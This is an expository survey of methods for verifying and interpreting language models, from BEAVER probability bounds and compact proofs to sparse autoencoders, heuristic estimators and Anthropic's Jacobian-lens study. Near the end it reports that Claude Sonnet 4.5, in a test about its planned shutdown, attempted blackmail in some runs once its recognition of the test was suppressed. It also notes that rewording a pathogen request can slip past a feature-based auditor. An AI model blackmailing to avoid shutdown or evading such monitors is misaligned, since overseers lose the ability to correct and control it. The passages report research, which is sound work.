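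The theory covers a transformer with one layer of attention, and the size of the table alone would make the theory hard to apply to a commercial model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table has about $6 \times 10^{18}$ cells, each of which requires running the network.

The second contribution is a statistical test that samples a model's output and checks whether its distribution is close to that of a given automaton. The test doesn't need access to the weights, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Suppose the automaton never produces a forbidden text, and the test shows with 95% confidence that the differences between the two distributions, summed over all texts, are at most 0.01. The model could still produce a forbidden text in up to one of every 200 answers.

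### BEAVER: bounds for one prompt

BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, bounds the probability that a model's response obeys a rule, but only for one prompt rather than many. The rule can be any program that reads a complete response and always returns the same verdict on it.

Suppose the prompt is a particular customer's email and the rule is that the reply must not contain a card number. BEAVER starts with an empty reply and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token, each of which starts a branch. It then picks the most probable unfinished branch, runs the model again and splits that branch into one for each possible next token. The probability of a branch is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if "Your" has probability 0.6 and "refund" follows it with probability 0.5, "Your refund" has probability 0.3. When a branch reaches the token that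 ends a reply, BEAVER checks whether the reply follows the rule.

At every point, all the probability is in one of three places. Say that complete replies that comply have a total probability of 0.70, complete replies that violate the rule have 0.05, and the remaining 0.25 is unexplored. If everything unexplored turned out to be a violation, the probability $P$ of compliance would be 0.70. If all of it complied, $P$ would be 0.95. Therefore

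$$0.70 \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - 0.05 = 0.95.$$

If the next reply has probability 0.02, it raises the lower bound to 0.72 if it complies with the rule and reduces the upper bound to 0.93 if it doesn't. The range can only shrink, so a user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no order resolves everything above a chosen probability in fewer runs of the model than picking the most probable branch first.

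Proving that a prompt is risky is much easier than proving that it is safe. If a company demands 99% compliance, the prompt in the example has already failed, even with a quarter of the probability unexplored, because $P$ can't exceed 0.95. To prove that the prompt passes, BEAVER would have to find compliant replies with a total probability of 0.99, which is a huge task when replies are long. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, no 100-token reply has a probability above 0.00003, and reaching a total of even 0.70 takes more than 26,000 replies.

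Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. BEAVER ran the model fewer times than a sampling-based method and certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky. They also drew prompts at random from a set of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same requests. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of these instructions were risky for every model and task. This is a statistical guarantee about one distribution of prompts.

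BEAVER's bounds hold for one set of weights, one prompt and one rule. Even adding a comma to the prompt means computing them again. The bounds also assume that the program picks tokens using the model's raw probabilities, but many products adjust those probabilities first. If the rule is a learned classifier, as it may be, the bounds apply to what the classifier accepts, even where it is wrong.

### Compared with the models on sale

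| Method | Largest language model | What the result covers | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial sets (Zhang and colleagues) | 124 million parameters, end to end | The next token after one text, for changes smaller than a swapped token | Depends on an error estimated from samples |
| Weighted automata (Agarwal and colleagues) | One layer of attention | The distribution of texts | Approximate, with stated confidence |
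| BEAVER (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 70 billion parameters | All responses to one prompt, under one rule | Proved bounds on a probability |

The companies behind the best-known commercial models generally don't publish the models' sizes, but GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as GPT-2 small. BEAVER comes much closer to that scale. A developer could run it on a commercial model, but outsiders usually can't because they don't get the full list of next-token probabilities. Even the developer would get a result for only one prompt at a time. Customers can type any of $10^{94}$ different 20-token messages, and most products accept far longer ones.

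## Can an understanding of a model's internals be turned into a proof?

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN treat a network as a long list of arithmetic operations and use no knowledge of what it has learned to do. Someone who knows how the network reaches its answers might find a much shorter proof. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that knowledge by identifying the computations that a network's weights and activations carry out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a transformer so small that they could also run it on every input and compare their proofs with its actual performance.

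### A transformer that picks the largest of four numbers

The transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. Its one layer consists of a single attention step. Gross and colleagues trained 151 versions from different random starting weights, and on average these gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

Two mechanisms produce almost all of this behaviour. First, larger numbers get higher attention scores, with an average increase of 1.236 from one number to the next. Since softmax takes exponentials, each number gets about $e^{1.236} \approx 3.4$ times as much attention as the number just below it. Second, the network copies whatever it attends to into its output.

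On the input 12, 50, 3, 49, these average figures give 50 about 77% of the attention, 49 about 22%, and the other two almost none, so the output for 50 is highest. The input 50, 49, 49, 49 is harder, but 50 still gets 53%, more than the three 49s together.

The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only $7^4 = 2{,}401$ of the 16,777,216 possible inputs consist entirely of such numbers. The weights also contain some leftover effects. For example, a number's position slightly affects the attention it gets. When Gross and colleagues set that effect to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

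That experiment is good evidence that position doesn't matter, but it doesn't prove it, because the leftovers are still in the network and might change the answer on an input nobody has tested.

### Three proofs of the same property

The theorem is a lower bound $b$ on accuracy when all inputs are equally likely:

$$\frac{\text{number of inputs } x \text{ with } f_w(x) = \max(x)}{64^4} \;\ge\; b.$$

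Unlike local robustness, this claim covers every input, but it is about an average, so a bound of 95% allows wrong answers on one input in twenty.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program, given any weights for this kind of transformer, never returns a figure above the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on the actual weights. The run is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

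The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 inputs. It takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion, and gives the exact accuracy. It requires no understanding of how the network works.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. In the input 12, 50, 3, 49, the numbers 12 and 3 both draw a little attention away from 50, and their joint effect is a weighted average of the effects that each would have alone. So if the network answers 50 on both 12, 50, 12, 49 and 3, 50, 3, 49, it must also answer 50 on the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. These can be chosen in at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ ways. The proof also saves work by assuming the least favourable order instead of checking every order. It takes about $2^{25}$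 operations, or 34 million, and certifies 95.31% of inputs. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly inputs that the network gets right but for which this argument fails.

The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every triple. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number that receives it, so any number well below the largest gets very little. The proofs can therefore group all such numbers together and assume the input contains whichever one would do the most damage. The best of these proofs takes about $2^{21}$ (2 million) operations and certifies 70.2%.

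| Proof | Facts about the network that it uses | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Attention averages; order hardly matters | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | As above | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row uses a fact about the network to improve a bound with almost no extra computation. Suppose one part of a network contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y + z$, where $y$ lies between 0 and 10 and $z$ between −0.1 and 0.1. The total is $z$, so it never falls below −0.1. A proof that saves time by finding the minimum of each part separately gets $0 + (-10.1) = -10.1$, because it lets $y$ be 0 in one part and 10 in the other. The trick avoids this by splitting the second part into its average over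 $z$, which is $-y$, and a small remainder. The proof adds $-y$ to the first part before taking any minimum, and the bound becomes −0.1. Choosing this split requires knowing that the second part varies a lot with $y$ and hardly at all with $z$.

### Why shorter proofs need more understanding

A proof becomes shorter by leaving out cases, and each omission needs a reason that holds for these particular weights. Gross and colleagues count the numbers a proof leaves unexplained, meaning those it must still compute from the network once its structural assumptions are in place. Brute force leaves about $2^{30}$, or a billion, which matches a table with 64 outputs for each of the $64^4$ inputs. The cubic proof leaves about $2^{14}$, and the sub-cubic proof about $2^{13}$. Across their 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. They call this correlation suggestive,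 and it comes from a single task.

They also found that the steps they couldn't shorten tended to be the ones they understood least. The main example is the copying step, which they could not bound without multiplying out the weight matrices in full.

A mistaken explanation can't lead to a false theorem with this method, because the general argument holds for any weights. If the explanation fits the network badly, the program returns a low bound. Several of the short proofs treat the table of attention scores as one simple pattern, in which only the size of the attended number counts. Among the 151 networks, those that fitted this pattern more closely got better bounds from proofs of the same length. The bound can therefore measure how well the explanation fits the network. Most other tests of an explanation only check it on the inputs that somebody tried.

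### When small errors add up

Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by removing the parts of the network it doesn't cover, or replacing them with typical values, and checking that the behaviour remains. For a proof, they must instead set those parts to whatever values would hurt accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

The worst-case error can far exceed the typical error, even in a simple sum. If 100 unexplained terms each lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the total error could be as large as 1, but it is typically around 0.1 if each term is 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The gap widens when later steps also multiply the errors.

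The four-number transformer already has this problem. Its table of attention scores is the product of four matrices, and the main pattern in that table is about 620 times as strong as the next. Each of the four matrices is also close to a simple pattern. But when Gross and colleagues bounded the leftover error in each matrix separately and assumed the four errors combined in the worst possible way, the result was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became useless. Multiplying out the matrices would have shown that the errors mostly cancel, but that takes a lot of computation, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

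Another proof strategy relied on bounding the leftover error in the path that carries the last number around the attention step. It certified 63.3% accuracy with a careful bound but only 0.00034% with a cruder one, or about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks the errors just happen not to build up, as random errors usually don't, and that there is no short explanation for this. If so, researchers could understand everything that is simple enough to understand about a network and still be unable to write a short proof. This is a more serious obstacle than a lack of computing power, and it should be worse in networks with more layers than the one-layer transformer in this experiment.

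### Later compact proofs

*Compact Proofs* covered only one task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that learn a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third, such as adding hours on a clock face. Researchers had already explained these networks, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that two earlier papers had explained the same model in contradictory ways.

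The verifier in *Towards a unified and verified understanding* first builds an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly. It then computes how far the idealised network scores the right answer above the others, and how much the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is too large for that difference to overturn, the real network must also be right. In one of the older explanations, each neuron gives a constant value on certain subsets of the group, called cosets. This would have allowed a short proof, since checking one element per subset would be enough, but flaws in the explanation prevented it. The paper proposes a new explanation, which led to informative accuracy bounds for most of the trained networks.

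Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods using standards from the philosophy of science. They call compact proofs promising because the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple, but they add that nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

One practical obstacle is that a person has to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to automate this with a crosscoder, an additional network that learns to describe the activations of many layers as one list of features. The proof would go through the model layer by layer. If the description is off by at most $\varepsilon$ before a layer, and the layer can magnify a difference by a factor of at most $K$, then after the layer

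$$\text{error} \;\le\; K\varepsilon + \text{new error in this layer}.$$

Some of the new error appears because several features act on the same neuron, so the layer's output isn't the sum of what each feature would produce alone. In a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total feature strength on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the quality of the description. The resulting bounds are informative for an individual layer of neurons, but for the whole model they are still too loose to rule anything out.

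### What "certified" means for larger language models

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with much larger models, including TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B. The method copies each block of layers into a separate, explicit format and runs the original and the copy on the same prompts. It then writes a certificate containing the measured differences and cryptographic fingerprints of the files. Anyone who has the files can repeat the run and confirm the figures. On a set of difficult prompts, a TinyLlama assembled from copied blocks matched the original's perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, to within 0.00006.

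The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the copies contain the original weights and the only differences came from how two programs carry out the same arithmetic. The experiments didn't simplify or explain anything. The reported run for the first block of GPT-2 small used two prompts, and a block can count as certified when it reproduces only 94% of the tokens to within the tolerance.

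*BlockCert* does include a real theorem, which Andric proved in Lean. If block $i$ and its copy never differ by more than $\varepsilon_i$ on any input, and block $j$ never magnifies a difference by more than a factor $L_j$, then the outputs of the two full models differ by at most

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

With 20 blocks, errors of 0.001 and no magnification, the bound is 0.02. If every block could double a difference, the bound would be about 1,049. The theorem requires values of $\varepsilon_i$ that hold for all inputs, but the certificates contain only values measured on the chosen prompts. Andric points this out and explicitly claims no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model. A *BlockCert* certificate therefore records a test that others can repeat.

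*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Zhang and colleagues, proves a property of a very small part of GPT-2 itself. Each layer of GPT-2 small runs 12 attention steps, called heads, in parallel. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that attend from the second mention of a name to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 60 sentences with a repeated name. Head 10 did it in all 60 and head 1 in 36. They then let every number in the embeddings vary by up to 0.0005 and tried to prove that the pattern stays the same. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for head 10 and on only one for head 1. When they allowed variations of up to 0.002, they could not prove it for either head on any sentence.

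So two heads with the same label were very different, which nobody could have learned by looking at single inputs. In a broader comparison with variations of up to 0.001, the method certified the most-attended token in 70.2% of first-layer cases. An attack broke the pattern in another 27.3%, which left only 2.5% undecided. In the second layer, the method certified 47.9% of cases, while 78.1% survived attack. The first-layer results rest on analysis alone, but those from the second layer on depend on the sampled error estimate that also weakens the end-to-end result for GPT-2. A theorem about where a head attends also doesn't show what the rest of the model does with the information.

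### Are the explanations themselves faithful?

Most explanations of large language models describe a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder, rather than the model itself. Researchers train this network to reproduce a layer's activations from a short list of features with readable labels, then read the labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff show that rewording a sentence can completely change this reading. In their example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features for "culture" in the biological sense, so an auditor watching the features would block it. After a small change of wording, the main features concern workplace culture, and the same auditor would let the request through.

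They measured the effect in five families of models with public weights. For each sentence, they took the 20 strongest features before and after rewording and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. After replacing one word with a synonym, this overlap was between 0.27 and 0.70 at the layer where it was lowest, depending on the model and the kind of replacement network. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it was between 0.05 and 0.38. An overlap of 0.05 means the lists share only about two of their 20 features.

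Overlap alone can't show whether a replacement network is useful, because one that always displayed the same harmless features would score perfectly and the auditor would learn nothing from it. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used a verifier to bound the largest difference between a layer of GPT-2 and its replacement over a whole region of activations. The bound was substantial throughout and grew in later layers. Attacks found real differences that grew in the same way, so the result can't be due only to loose bounds.

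Retraining the replacement for layer 6 to account for the verifier's bounds cut the certified difference by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in place under rewording. This is partly because GPT-2's own predictions are unstable, and a faithful description of an unstable model has to be unstable too. The bounds also hold only for a region that Ladner and Althoff built around sampled activations, so a rewording they didn't sample could lead to activations outside it. A replacement network can also be accurate and still have no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

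These results improve on unverified explanations because they measure the gap. But the gap is large, so an auditor who reads features currently has nothing close to a proof of what the model is computing.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation that also funded *Compact Proofs*, is pursuing an alternative to proof. Mathematicians often estimate quantities with confidence when they can't prove anything useful about them. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with prime numbers. If $N$ is a billion, the range from $e^N$ to $e^N + 1000N$ should contain about 1,000 primes, because about one in $N$ whole numbers of that size is prime. One can be quite sure that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, but proving it may require a search that no computer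 could finish.

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It relies on a presumption of independence, which treats two parts of a problem as unrelated until someone points out a relationship. A heuristic estimator is a program, so far mostly hypothetical, that takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess of the quantity's value.

Suppose the quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information about the digits, each should be 4.5 on average, so the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. Then someone shows that the sixth digit of $\sqrt{101}$ is 5, and the estimate becomes $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. The sixth digit of $\sqrt{102}$ is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate is 78, which is the exact sum.

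Christiano and colleagues compare such an estimator to a proof checker, which also evaluates arguments without having to find them. If an argument proves that the quantity lies between two limits, the estimate should lie between them too. The estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, since otherwise it could correct them in advance. Turning these requirements into a working method has proved hard. For one simple-looking family of problems, Christiano and colleagues show that computing a certain kind of accurate estimate is NP-hard, like the problems that neural network verifiers face.

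Heuristic arguments are appealing for neural networks because they don't have to assume that unexplained errors combine in the worst way. In the example of 100 errors of 0.01 each, a heuristic argument would treat the errors as unrelated and estimate a typical total of 0.1 instead of 1. The estimate would change if someone later discovered that the errors are all in the same direction.

### Estimating without samples

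In May 2026, ARC researchers published a case in which this works. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The networks are plain stacks of layers with no attention.

A single ReLU illustrates the idea. If its input $z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is

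$$\int_0^\infty z\,\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dz \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \;\approx\; 0.399.$$

Someone who instead drew random inputs and averaged the results would need about 3,400 of them for a typical error of 0.01.

In a full network, the inputs to later layers are only roughly normal, and they depend on one another. The method therefore passes a summary of the activations from layer to layer, containing their means, variances and covariances. Versions that use more computation also include further quantities called cumulants, which describe how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The method uses exact rules to calculate how the weights transform the summary, approximates each ReLU with a series, and drops everything above a chosen order.

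For networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. Operation counts also somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the current code spends most of its running time on steps that add little to the count. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and sufficiently wide networks, one version beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes that the activation functions are smoother than the ReLU and that fairly high accuracy is required.

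The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output exceeds a threshold, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, the relative error was under 30%. A sample of 5,695 inputs would contain no such event 99 times out of 100, so the tester would estimate the probability as zero. An estimate as good as Wu and colleagues' would be very useful for something like an assistant that makes a disastrous payment once in half a million emails.

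All of these networks were untrained. Their weights were random, so no part had learned to work with any other, and the presumption of independence was about as safe as it can be. Training, however, selects weights for what they do in combination. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary sampling, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only before training begins. They expect that an estimator for trained networks would have to separate what training put into the weights from what is still random, and that it would probably need a record of the training process, which outsiders rarely have.

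The inputs were also artificial, since they followed a normal distribution with a known formula. There is no such formula for real inputs such as customers' emails, and Wu and colleagues list how to handle inputs known only through examples as an open problem.

### What an estimate gives up

A single previously unnoticed relationship can overturn an estimate based on presumed independence, whereas a checked proof stays valid as long as its assumptions hold. The theorem of Wu and colleagues doesn't remove this weakness, because it bounds only the estimator's average error over random draws of the weights. The error for one particular network could be much larger, especially if someone chose the weights to mislead the estimator. The estimate also has no statistical confidence level, because it isn't based on a random sample of inputs. The main reason to believe it is that the method has been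 accurate on similar networks.

In exchange, an estimator could give useful figures when a sound bound is vacuous and a sample contains no failures. An estimate of one wrongful refund in ten million emails could help the refund company choose between two versions of its assistant, even if the estimate were off by a factor of two. But the company couldn't advertise the estimate as proved, and a fraudster who found one reliable trick could make it wrong within a day.

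## What do interpretability tools establish about how a model reasons?

A compact proof needs an explanation that accounts for every input, and so far only very small networks have such an explanation. Most interpretability research aims only to find out what information a model holds partway through a computation and whether that information affects the answer.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Anthropic's study of its own models, includes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The model probably identified the animal as a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers have four main tools for checking a guess like this.

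### Probes, autoencoders, patching and tracing

A probe is a small program, usually a linear formula, that reads one chosen fact from a model's activations. To make a probe for "spider", Gurnee and colleagues average the activations over prompts that hint at a spider in different ways, then subtract the average over prompts about all the concepts in the test. If the activations for a new prompt score highly, they contain the information that the animal is a spider.

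A model might not use the information that a probe recovers. For example, a probe might recover a customer's nationality from the refund assistant's activations because names and nationalities are correlated, even if nationality had no effect on refunds. A low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, since a linear probe misses anything the model stores in a more complicated form. Each probe also tests for only the one concept that somebody chose to look for.

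With a sparse autoencoder, one of the replacement networks from the previous section, nobody has to choose the concepts in advance. It describes a list of activations $h$ as

$$h = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots + a_n d_n + e,$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, nearly all the strengths $a_i$ are zero for any one input, and $e$ is what the features fail to reproduce. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An active "spider" feature shows that the activations contain that direction, but the label is a guess about what the direction stands for, and the model might not use it. If no such feature is active, the autoencoder may simply not have one, or the information may be in $e$. Ladner and Althoff's bounds for GPT-2 allow for a substantial $e$.

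Activation patching gives evidence about causes because researchers change some activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. In the spider prompt, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the other activations unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unspoken step of this kind, swaps made the expected answer the top answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

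A successful swap shows that those activations affect that output. When a swap fails, as 30 to 46% of these did, the model may not have used the concept, may have stored it in a different direction, or may have reached the answer by another route as well. Successful patches also don't give a full account of the model's reasoning. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* points out that two patches made together may not produce the sum of their separate effects.

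Circuit tracing aims to show a whole chain of steps. It treats the network as approximately linear near the activations for one prompt, estimates how strongly each feature influences later ones, and draws the result as a graph. For the spider prompt, arrows might lead from "webs" to "spider" and from "spider" to "8". Researchers can patch a feature to test the arrows that leave it. The graph covers only that prompt and omits whatever the features left in $e$, so an arrow may be missing because the features are incomplete, not because the model skips that step.

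### Two explanations of one small network

More than one explanation of a network may pass the same interpretability tests. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability and ask whether its tests allow only one explanation of a network.

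A network small enough to check by hand shows why they might not. It takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and should compute XOR, which is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. One hidden neuron computes $u = 2a + b$ and another computes $v = a + 2b$. The network answers 1 if $u + v$ lies between 1.5 and 4.5.

| $a, b$ | $u, v$ | OR/AND reading: is $u$ > 0.5, is $v$ > 2.5? | Copy reading: is $u$ > 1.5, is $v$ > 1.5? | Answer |
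|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | no, no | no, no | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | yes, no | no, yes | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | yes, no | yes, no | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | yes, yes | yes, yes | 0 |

In the OR/AND reading, $u$ means "at least one input is 1" and $v$ means "both inputs are 1", and the network outputs 1 when $u$ is true and $v$ is false. In the copy reading, $u$ stands for $a$ and $v$ for $b$, and the network outputs 1 when they differ. Both readings match the activations and outputs on every possible input, but they describe different steps.

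Patching can help here by taking $u$ from one input and $v$ from another, which gives 12 combinations that never occur in normal use. For example, when $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, the OR/AND reading predicts 1 and the copy reading predicts 0. The sum is 1, so the network answers 0. Over all 12 combinations, the copy reading predicts 10 answers correctly and the OR/AND reading 7. Neither is perfect because the network counts how many inputs are 1, since $u + v = 3(a + b)$.

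Swaps don't always narrow down the possible explanations this much. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network that compute XOR correctly without the rest), each with an average of about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. In a separate search, they took only two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out each algorithm's steps. They found 159 ways to match neurons to steps that passed every swap test, including some for each algorithm.

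The median number of labelled circuits grew with the size of the network, from 38 for networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 for networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

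These networks are tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale needs to show why. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem in their experiments, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Causal abstraction and its limits

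The swap tests come from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the activations. In the XOR network, each reading has its own map, which consists of two thresholds.

How much a match between a network and an algorithm shows depends on how complicated the map between them may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no limit on complexity, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must lead to different activations, and every output must be reachable from some activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then work out the input from the activations, run the algorithm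 itself, and pick new activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. In that case, the match would show only that the map was complicated enough to do this.

This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a model should complete a sentence like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With flexible maps, an algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights in 100% of swap tests, even though these models had no training and so couldn't have learned the algorithm. The algorithm also matched the smallest trained models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task either.

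The proof doesn't apply if the map has to be linear, so a good linear match is much better evidence. But there is strong evidence that networks store some concepts in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow. Their experiments do suggest that a map's complexity is informative, though, because simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on. So if a simple map works on a trained network but fails on a random one, that is some evidence about what training did.

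Researchers can also compare explanations by their predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish how well an explanation fits the data that led to it from how well it predicts unseen data. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves the fit by more than it increases the complexity. The copy and OR/AND readings fit the four original inputs equally well, and researchers could distinguish them only by their predictions for the new combinations of activations. The compact proofs in the previous section are a stricter test.

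For some purposes, it may not matter which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues note that one could settle for explanations that predict or control behaviour. If the refund company wants to stop a certain kind of mistaken payment, either explanation will do if it leads to a fix that works. But an auditor who must determine whether the assistant used a customer's surname needs to know which explanation is right, because one might involve the surname and the other might not.

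### The words a model is ready to say

The "spider" and "ant" directions come from a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, the Jacobian lens. It looks for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ for token $t$. A small change to them alters the activations in the final layer, for that token and the ones after it. The method averages this effect over a thousand prompts:

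$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over prompts, tokens } t \text{ and later positions } t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The lens ranks tokens by how strongly their directions are present. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", it showed the intermediate results 21 and 42, then the answer 49, in successively later layers of Opus 4.5.

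Usually only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these directions can describe. Swaps of an unspoken step, such as "spider", took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction works only because it already contains some of the answer "8". If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

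In the most informative experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used ordinary probes, rather than the lens, to find the unspoken step in 90 prompts. They split each probe into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it alone changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the J-space fixed, so that the remainder couldn't act through it, the rate fell to 6%.

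An autoencoder could reproduce 90% of the variance in a model's activations and still miss most of what determines the answer. The share of variance reproduced is the most natural measure of how much an explanation leaves out, but it can be misleading for this reason.

The lens covers only a small part of the model's activity, as the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

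The same concept can matter for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions. The model then said French when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" was readable from the activations in all of these tasks, so a probe would have detected it whether or not the model was using the concept in this form.

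The lens is also useful for studying behaviour that worries developers. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, but it did in 13 of 180 runs when Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty words related to tests and fiction. So recognising the test was one reason for the good behaviour, though the model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of the altered runs.

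Anthropic carried out this study on its own commercial models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. It invited comments from outside experts and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of these experts, Dehaene and Naccache, are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the study was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Such commentary is useful criticism, but it isn't a replication. Outsiders can more easily check the method on models with public weights, and lens results for some of these are already online.

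### Models designed to be interpretable

The tools discussed so far all try to explain a finished model. Guide Labs, a start-up, thinks developers should build models to be interpretable from the start. It wants a loan officer, for example, to be able to check whether a model unfairly relies on an applicant's race or gender. In February 2026 it released a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that users can trace any token the model generates to the prompt, to concepts people understand and to the training data.

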